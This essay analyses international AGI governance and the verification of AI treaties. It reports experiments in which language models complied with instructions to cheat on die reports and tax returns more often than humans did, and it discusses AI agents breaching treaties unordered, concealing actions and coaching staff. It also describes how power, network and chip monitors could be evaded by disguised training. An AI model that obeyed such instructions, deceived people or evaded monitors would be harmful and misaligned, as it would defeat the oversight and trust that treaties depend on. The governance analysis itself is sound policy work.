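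Deciding which threshold applies to an order is harder. An order to improve three members' missile defences harms nobody directly, yet it could make a fourth member's nuclear deterrent useless. Whoever decides has much of the power that the keys were supposed to divide. The keys also don't protect outsiders, because five members can agree unanimously to attack a sixth state. If someone could build an AGI that refused orders in breach of a treaty, it would help with both problems.

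The keys also have to control the orders given to the AGI, but Forethought's split key only unlocks the weights. Once the model is running, its operators can instruct it without asking the founders to unlock it again, so the voting rules decide what it does. Forethought wants the AGI's design to prevent loyalty to any single country. But its list of major decisions does not include choosing tasks for an AGI already in use, and a simple majority settles any decision not on the list. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could choose those tasks alone, even if the AGI were loyal to the project as a whole.

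The safeguard for major decisions also has a gap. Forethought's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty text omits the founders' agreement. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent of shares open to later investors, but they receive no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty by itself. Requiring the founders' agreement in the treaty text would close the gap.

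### How a joint project could fail

The host state might seize the project. Forethought includes the kill switches and the split key mainly to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. Early signs would be physical, such as the host replacing the guards, turning foreign staff away, or finding reasons to postpone a test of the kill switches. But a host that controls the building can spend months learning how to disconnect the switches. The split key also offers little protection if the host takes the computers while the model is running, unless the chips can keep the weights encrypted during use. Forethought proposes this encryption only "if technically feasible".

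A member might copy the weights without anyone noticing, because the original would stay in place. Inspectors could look for unexplained outgoing data or a missing storage device. Much later, they might notice that a member's supposedly home-grown AI makes the same odd mistakes as the joint one. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that the American military hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for four years despite a workforce of about 130,000. But the project was hidden only from the public, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, the main rival, so it is a poor example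 for their case.

Staff could take home knowledge that no search would detect. MAGIC would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and forbid them to do similar work after leaving. But a government that wanted its scientists' knowledge would be unlikely to prosecute them for sharing it. A cluster of resignations by scientists from one country would be a warning sign, especially if they then stopped publishing. The plan for a CERN for AI, by contrast, relies on scientists taking new techniques back to their home institutions. That is reasonable among allies with nothing to hide, but rivals in a joint project would be training staff for each other's secret programmes.

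A member running such a programme might keep its best researchers at home and send its second-best to the joint project, or be slow to hand over its share of chips. Inspectors would search for the programme itself with the same methods they would use under any agreement.

Deadlock is the easiest failure to anticipate because it has visible early signs. Budgets are late, members keep extending temporary arrangements, and some start to set aside their own chips in case the project collapses. Intelsat dealt with deadlock by lowering its voting threshold. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the United States needed support from others with 8.5 per cent of the votes instead of 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it forever. A falling threshold suits budgets, but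 it would be dangerous for orders that could harm a member, because a hostile majority could wait for the threshold to fall and then approve them. The treaty should also specify what the AGI does during a deadlock. If it continues its last approved tasks, members who like those tasks have a reason to prolong the dispute.

### Promises to share the benefits

A state that gives up its own programme will want something in return. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific results such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to share. Later, members would split the profits from AI that can do much of the work people now do. In MSADS, quotas would give populous or needy countries more computing than they could get in a race.

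Under Forethought's more detailed terms, a country outside the project counts as "in good standing" if it trains no frontier models without permission and attacks no member. It may buy restricted access to the AI and trade in AI products, and the members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It also gets part of a 10 per cent shareholding reserved for such countries, half of which is divided equally and half by population.

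These shares would be worth very different amounts. Suppose the project makes a profit of $1 trillion in a year and 190 countries qualify. The half that is split equally would give each country about $260 million. China, with roughly 17 per cent of the world's people, would also get about $8.5 billion from the other half, for a total of nearly $9 billion. The United States would get $520 billion. China could buy more shares by joining, but the basic offer is small compensation for abandoning its own AGI.

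A lagging state also has reason to doubt that it would receive what it was promised. The members decide who is in good standing, and a country that loses that status is excluded from all AI-related trade. It would have no AGI of its own to retaliate with, and the promise becomes less credible as the project's lead grows. Vyshinsky's fear that a foreign-run authority could paralyse a country's development applies more strongly here, because AGI could affect nearly every industry.

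A promise of benefits is more believable if states receive them early and can keep them. Intelsat's members could use its inventions freely and own their ground stations, so they held something of value whatever happened to the organisation. An AGI project might similarly offer a state published medical research, money paid before it closes its own programme, or a data centre on its soil. A key to the AGI would be worth more than any of these, because a state with real power over the orders given to the AGI could defend its other benefits. But each new keyholder makes deadlock or a leak more likely, and Hausenloy and colleagues would limit access to the most advanced research for similar reasons. States without a key would have to accept the promise largely on trust.

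### When a joint project needs less verification than a cap

States can check each other's compliance more easily inside a joint project than between separate ones. Each member's staff can watch the training and read the record of orders given to the AGI, and the members already share much of what a rival would want to hide from inspectors under a cap.

Baruch's simple test of possession could also work for AI if states moved nearly all their advanced chips into the project. Any large cluster elsewhere would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. MSADS comes closest to proposing this. It would require a large sacrifice, though, because companies use AI chips for many ordinary purposes, whereas few need to enrich uranium. MAGIC would leave chips in commercial data centres and require cloud companies to block training runs above the limit, with governments checking one another's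 enforcement. Forethought's design would also leave members with their own chips. Both designs would need the same checks outside the project as a cap would.

No design for a joint project removes the need to search for hidden chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that advanced development outside a joint project would be illegal, and someone has to check that it isn't happening. Once the project succeeds, the search has to be more thorough than a training cap requires. A state training its own model on a hidden cluster would need months, during which inspectors might find the cluster, but a state that had stolen the joint project's weights could skip training and start giving the AGI orders the same day, perhaps on far fewer chips.

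A joint project reduces the need for verification most if it begins before any state has AGI and includes nearly all advanced chips. If the members already have AGIs, each has to delete its own, and, as with a ban on possession, the others can't be sure that no hidden copies remain.

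## Checking where the chips are and what they run

A state that has accepted a cap, or moved its chips into a joint project, could still keep a secret cluster or use its declared chips for unreported work. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips and then check what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into four subgoals.

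| Compute | What inspectors must establish | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The reported work really produced the reported models and outputs | A company reports one training run and submits a model from another |
| Declared | Those models, data and code meet the treaty's rules | A reported model is more capable than the treaty allows |
| Undeclared | Reported work accounts for everything that known data centres do | A data centre reports customer service but also trains a new model |
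| Undeclared | Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | A ministry runs 5,000 unregistered chips |

Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They look for checks that would work even against a state determined to cheat, and that would not reveal an honest state's models, data or code.

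One proposal has six "layers" of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could check compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to evade all six. If three layers each missed a breach 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. It is harder to count on the layers failing independently when the cheating state has an obedient AGI, because a very capable AGI can plan for every layer at once.

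### Counting the chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The chip supply chain is concentrated, which makes it fairly easy to watch. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so the size of any single building is becoming less informative.

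| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Available today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records and registers | How many chips each owner should have | Purchases and expansion plans | Partly, through customs data and export controls | Chips made at home or sold before records began |
| Site visits | Number and type of chips in a building | Layout, equipment and security | Yes | The host must let inspectors in |
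| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's position | Partly | Coarse, and only as good as the chip's security |
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings that give off a lot of heat | Little that a rival cannot already see | Yes | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity data | Rough computing capacity of a site | Grid data and working patterns | Yes, for large sites | Too coarse for small breaches |

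The accounting is simple in principle. Suppose factory and customs records show that a country has received a million AI chips. Owners have registered 960,000, and inspectors have watched another 25,000 being destroyed. That leaves 15,000 chips unexplained. They are only 1.5 per cent of the total, but at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run, in about two days.

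Governments already collect much of this information. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's chip imports with what its declared data centres need. They cite as a precedent the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of American defence equipment before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they do suspected money laundering. Both methods work better on a country that imports its chips than on one that makes them.

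Under Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Critics called this Orwellian. The post likens the rules to those the United States has for medicines such as Xanax, which still costs about $14 for a month's supply. The comparison is a fair reply about cost, but it is less reassuring about cheating, because a data centre hiding chips might have its government's help, unlike a pharmacy hiding pills.

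Inspectors also need to examine the chips in person to count them, check for tampering and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if the host government agreed.

A chip could also help establish its own location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Servers in several cities narrow the area further. Nvidia plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the accuracy at about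 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

That is good enough to show that a chip has gone to a distant country, but not to tell a declared data centre from an undeclared one across town. The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would prove its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this.

### Looking for hidden data centres

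Supply records will always have gaps, so verification also requires looking for the data centres themselves. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect the heat data centres give off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

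Electricity use is the other obvious clue. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as a town of ten thousand homes. A site with 100 would draw 140 kilowatts, closer to what a supermarket uses. This helps explain why the MIRI draft predicts that large sites would be much easier to find than small ones.

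Economists have similarly compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth to judge whether officials were exaggerating. Wasil and colleagues expect such data to reveal large violations but think smaller ones would need finer measurements.

None of this evidence shows what the computers are for. A warm building full of servers might be training an AI or streaming films, so a suspicious image is mainly a reason to ask for a site visit. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and human sources, and insiders may know of a site that no satellite would show. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find such intelligence hard to check. A government that accuses a rival based on a secret source may not convince other countries.

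### What the declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its owner is telling the truth about what it runs. The methods for checking this differ considerably in how much they reveal.

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Available today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and model a chip is running | Potentially everything, unless the chip releases only a summary | Basic versions | Both sides must trust the chip and its makers |
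| Network taps | Data moving between chips or leaving the building | Models and user data, unless the tap keeps only fingerprints | Prototypes | The tap itself must be secure and cover every connection |
| Limits on network speed | That groups of chips cannot efficiently train together | Volume of traffic | Prototypes | Training methods that need less communication |
| Power and current sensors | The broad kind of work | Activity patterns | Prototypes | Disguised work and unreliable reference recordings |
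| Re-running part of the work | That a reported job is genuine | Code, data and weights, to the computers that repeat it | Pilots | Needs very secure computers and complete records |

Inspectors could learn the most from features inside the chip. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. Nvidia's Confidential Computing runs a program in a sealed-off area that can prove which code it is running without revealing the data. But Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with these features, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. An American inspector would have to rely on a Chinese chip inside a Chinese data centre, and vice versa. States might have to replace chips that are too insecure.

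Another option is to place a separate guard processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Such devices are called FlexHEGs, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, after which data centres could fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed FlexHEGs as needing research, along with meters that count a chip's operations.

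A network tap is a device on a cable that copies passing data. Storing all the data would expose the operator's secrets, so a tap can store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and time-stamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre.

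If inspectors later ask about a particular afternoon, the operator has to produce work that matches that afternoon's fingerprints. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. It can't determine whether the declared work is allowed, so somebody else has to judge that. Cankaya adds in *Research Note* that engineers can fit taps to existing data centres, at the outer edge or between the machines inside.

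Inspectors could also limit the speed of the network between groups of chips. A large training run divides the work among many groups, which must exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. Groups that only run a finished model exchange very little. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to 1.3 terabytes, so each group has to send about 130 gigabytes a second to finish a step every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, users would notice no difference, but each exchange of corrections would take a day and a half instead of ten seconds.

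Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two linked machines with four chips in total. Training sent at least 2 gigabytes a second from one machine to the other, while generating text, images and video stayed below 1 megabyte a second, apart from a brief spike when the model loaded. They also tried a training method designed to need less communication. It cut the data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and they conclude that the limit still works against it. Methods that reduce communication further remain the main threat. The monitoring software also ran on the operator's machines, so a real inspector would want proof that nobody had altered it.

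### Reading the electricity

A sensor on a chip's power supply can help distinguish training from inference without access to the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a program trained to do this from the current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the program was right 97 per cent of the time on families of models it hadn't been trained on. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. A 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari, which used readings from inside nine types of chip, reached 98 per cent in general but only 43 per cent against one disguise.

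Both studies trained their programs to recognise forbidden work, so the programs can miss disguises that nobody thought of. Kimpson instead trained his program to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours, including training hidden in five different ways. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

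These results are impressive, but they come from a single chip running a model about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and the method would be harder to use at scale. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour, so they would need some way to combine readings before investigating. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

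The check also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which are a nuisance but at least alert inspectors to a problem. If an operator has contaminated the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures, but not all. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording as closely as they later supervise the data centre.

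Even a perfect training detector has the same gap as a training cap: it would miss an existing AGI that is planning an attack.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test a specific claim, such as "these chips were used to serve customers throughout March", by repeating part of the work on other computers. The operator keeps a log of every job, with fingerprints that reveal any later changes. Inspectors pick entries at random, run them again and compare the results. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the two sides have to agree in advance how closely the results must match.

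Inspectors can then subtract the verified work from the chips' total capacity. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million, 200,000 are unexplained. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, so four months of such gaps would be enough for one.

The number of random checks needed is surprisingly small. If an operator misuses a fraction *p* of its chips, one check misses the misuse with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one misused chip is therefore

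1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the operator misuses 1 per cent of its chips, the probability that *n* random checks all miss the misuse is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, this must be no more than 0.05, so inspectors need *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 checks. The total number of chips hardly affects this result, so 299 checks are enough for ten thousand chips or ten million.

This assumes that the register is complete, since nobody can select a chip that isn't listed, and that the operator can't predict or influence the selection. It also assumes that misuse is happening during the period each check covers, and that the check recognises it. The required number of checks rises quickly when these last two assumptions fail.

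| Misuse | Reliability of each check | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips, all the time | Always recognises misuse | 299 |
| 1% of chips, all the time | Recognises misuse half the time | 598 |
| 1% of chips, one day in ten | Always recognises misuse | 2,995 |
| 1% of chips, three days a year | Always recognises misuse | About 36,000 |

The three-day case is realistic for a large state. Ten thousand H100s, one per cent of a stock of a million, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. If each of the 36,000 checks re-ran one day of one chip's work, together they would use only 0.01 per cent of the state's computing for the year. The difficulty is getting trustworthy records for every chip on every day, and checking them soon enough to act.

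Checks can also produce false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant chip, 299 checks of a fully compliant operator have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a second, more careful test before they reported a breach.

The computers that repeat the work also have to satisfy both sides. An operator won't send its model to a rival's machine, and the rival won't believe a result from the operator's machine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts. Both sets repeat the work, and the system compares the results and controls their release.

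Engineers have begun to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which is the right arrangement for equipment that has to withstand a hostile state. The description of the two projects includes no results yet.

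Re-running shows that a model produced certain outputs, but checking whether the model obeys the treaty's limits usually requires testing what it can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest running those tests in a sealed area of the chip and checking that the tested model is the one the owner uses, which would catch an owner who submitted a weaker model. But MIRI concedes in its 2026 summary of their work that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so inspectors could have the right model and still misjudge it.

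### How inspection can make a state less secure

Many of these methods give a rival useful information. A log may reveal a better way to train models, and a register of data centres also gives a rival a list of targets. The openness needed to prove compliance may therefore leave a state less safe, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

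The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman modelled the problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A deal requires enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that either can exploit what it learns. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

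A simplified version uses the earlier payoffs, where mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state and mutual attack 1. A state would accept inspection only if the exposure lowered its payoff by less than 2 points. With a penalty of 4 points for cheating, inspectors also needed a more than 50% chance of detecting a breach. The figures below are invented.

| Inspection | Chance of detecting a breach | Cost of exposed secrets | Would a deal hold? |
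|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and trade records | 30% | 0 | No, because cheating pays |
| The same, plus site visits | 60% | 1 | Yes |
| The same, plus detailed logs | 90% | 3 | No, because exposure costs too much |

If site visits raised the chance of detection to only 45 per cent, none of the options in the table would work and the states would have no deal. Better technology could make a deal possible by making detailed logs less revealing.

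Arms-control negotiators have disagreed over inspections before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. As War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts, instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections would have given each side opportunities to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed intrusive inspection.

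Cryptography may offer a better tradeoff between verification and secrecy for AI. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. For example, an inspector could learn that a training run stayed below the limit and nothing else about it.

The AI company Anthropic and its partners released a working prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular reply, and Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*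 (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

Producing the proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per chip. Proving every reply would be infeasible for a busy service, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7 per cent to its computing load. A valid proof shows where a reply came from but not whether the same chips did other work that day, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors.

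Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of an AI inspector that both sides trust. It could examine a secret model and report only whether the model complied. An obedient AGI might do this job very well, but it would follow its controller's instructions, and the controller might ask it to remember what it saw.

Confidential methods can't fully remove the trade-off, because the answer to a permitted question may itself be sensitive. A state that is far behind might not want its rival to learn how few chips it has. According to an article in War on the Rocks, better AI analysis worsens the trade-off because it helps inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking data as well as detect cheating. Two states with AGI would each have to assume that the other could learn a great deal from very little data.

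### Who should inspect

Arms control offers several models. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Most multilateral treaties can't work this way, because hundreds of pairs of states would have to inspect each other.

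*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It distinguishes inspection by the parties themselves, by an organisation that the treaty creates, and by an existing organisation.

| | Two-party treaties | Treaties with more parties |
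|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from an international organisation | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses protecting satellites and similar surveillance | All 10 in the database | None |
| Bans on concealment from such surveillance | All 7 in the database | None |

International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. These patterns reflect what governments agreed to and don't show which treaties caught more cheating, but they suggest that the choice of who inspects depends heavily on the number of parties. A pact between the United States and China could rely on each side's own inspectors, but a pact with fifty members would need an organisation whose findings seem less partisan.

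Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically. In past treaties, states have tended not to demand inspections of a suspect with a powerful ally, and with an automatic trigger no state would have to make an accusation. The trigger would have to be very reliable, because false alarms at the rate in Kimpson's test would keep inspectors travelling constantly.

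Staffing would be difficult too, because inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical-weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also become outdated sooner. The 1997 procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, but AI changes substantially every six to 24 months.

### What inspectors could do today

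Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better methods rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special-purpose verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

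The other reviews are broadly similar but differ in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they think states could probably get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Wasil and colleagues put more weight on methods that a state can use without permission, which are available now but reveal the least about what happens inside a building.

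This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report as well as his own, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues'. The 2026 experiments are a better check. They suggest that detecting training from outside a chip is feasible, at least on a few chips and against the disguises the researchers tried. They haven't yet shown any system working across a full-size data centre owned by a hostile government.

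A treaty signed now would therefore have to use cruder rules. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects a pause to mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allow the data centres to reopen. A shutdown would be expensive, but it has one advantage over a training cap when states already have AGI. An inspector with a power meter can check that a declared data centre is drawing almost no electricity and so isn't running an AGI, whatever its controller might have ordered.

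## Checking what an obedient AI has been told to do

Few states would leave their data centres shut for long. Once an AGI is running again, inspectors may know which model is on which chips but not what its controller has told it to do.

### One model, two orders

Suppose a government tells its AGI to find weaknesses in the national power grid so that engineers can repair them, and the next day tells it to find weaknesses in a rival's power grid and keep the list. Only the second order would break a treaty against preparing attacks, but the AGI's weights, chips and training history are identical on both days, and its electricity use is about the same.

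Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than inspectors of an obedient AGI would. A plant that makes bomb fuel has to enrich uranium much further than one that makes reactor fuel, and inspectors can measure the difference. An obedient AGI can do something unlawful without first being altered.

A breach of a rule on building AI leaves much more evidence than a breach of a rule on using it.

| Rule | What a breach leaves behind |
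|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Days or months of heavy work on many chips |
| No large unregistered cluster | Gaps in the sales records, heat, a power connection |
| No planning of attacks on other states | A private instruction and some ordinary-looking computing |
| No attacks on other states | Damage or signs of a break-in, if the victim notices them |

Baker and colleagues include users' prompts and the model's answers in the data that a treaty could regulate, so a rule on use might be workable in principle. But their methods cover only large-scale computing, and they admit it is unclear whether an advanced AI must run at that scale to be dangerous.

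### The loyal-but-lawless agent

Governments could always give unlawful orders in secret, but they needed people to carry them out. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi give five reasons to expect more breaches when the subordinate is a "loyal-but-lawless" agent, an AI that serves its controller without regard to law or treaty.

Treaties often forbid things that many officials would rather not do anyway, and some officials would refuse. A loyal-but-lawless AI agent has no such scruples and is less likely to tell a journalist afterwards. Such agents can also share information freely because they are all equally discreet, whereas human plotters have to withhold some information from one another. Frozen assets, travel bans and international prosecution might deter a human official but give an AI little reason to hesitate. It also has no career or reputation to lose if a later government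 turns against the operation. AI agents may also be better than people at hiding what they did and for whom.

Sanctions still have some force, because the person who gave the order can lose money, office or the freedom to travel. Replacing staff with AI leaves fewer people to punish, but those people know more and bear more of the blame. However, they are also usually the best protected people in the country. It is uncertain whether AI will make intrusions easier to conceal, because the victims will have AI too, and it may be good at finding intruders.

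Maas and Olasunkanmi also worry that an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that its controller would benefit. An obedient AGI of the kind Herd describes would check first, so an agent that did this would be faulty in its obedience. Other states would struggle to tell such a breach from one that a government had ordered, and might assume every time that it was ordered. Even a government that meant to keep its promises would then face a commitment problem, because it would have difficulty proving its intentions. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that concern for reputation and fear of retaliation would still lead many states to keep their treaties.

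### The cheating experiments

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence about the missing scruples. It reports 13 experiments on what people ask others to do for them and whether the others do it.

In most of the experiments, a participant saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six. Over ten rolls, anyone could make a little extra money by lying.

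In a study of 597 people, about 95 per cent of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 per cent chose honest reporting when they specified what to report for each possible roll, and about half did when they picked a set of examples for the program to learn from. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures.

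People were evidently more willing to cheat when they didn't have to say so explicitly. A head of government might likewise be unwilling to order an attack on a rival's banks but willing to tell an AGI to "secure our position" without asking how.

Köbis and colleagues then compared human and machine subordinates. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and recruited another 975, who were paid for following them. They gave the same instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and each of the others 98 per cent.

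A further study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35 per cent tax on it to the Red Cross. The models refused more often when the victim was a charity, but still obeyed about 60 per cent of instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human subordinates obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money.

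The instructions differed much less. In the die game, people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans 85 per cent. Most of the extra cheating happened because machines complied more often than humans did.

These results apply only imperfectly to governments. The stakes were a few cents, and the subordinates were members of the public recruited online. A soldier or intelligence officer, selected for loyalty and trained to follow orders, would probably comply more often. The models are also old, and current ones might behave differently. But an obedient AGI should resemble the compliant models more than the reluctant people, because its makers designed it to follow instructions.

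The gap widens when a job needs many subordinates. If ten people each have a 40 per cent chance of complying, independently of one another, all ten comply about once in 10,000 attempts. Real plotters would improve those odds by choosing their ten more carefully. But if one copy of an AI model accepts the order, nine other copies probably will too, so the chance that all ten comply stays close to the chance for one.

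### Fewer people to question

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. All three are available now, and they rely largely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet.

A whistleblower programme would let employees confidentially see some of what their employer had told inspectors, so they could spot lies. Regular meetings in person would make it harder for the state to silence them, and rewards and anonymous reporting would encourage them to speak. In interviews, inspectors would look for conflicting accounts and keep to an agreed list of topics to protect other secrets. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

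Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that somebody talks within a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 5 | 5% |

If a government replaces 495 of 500 staff with obedient AIs, a secret that would almost certainly have been exposed will therefore probably stay hidden. Interviews also become less useful, because five people can agree on a story more easily than 500, and an AGI could coach each of them until their answers matched. Intelligence agencies lose potential informants but can still intercept messages and break into computers. Those methods might even reveal more than before, since a rival's most secret plans would now exist as text on a machine.

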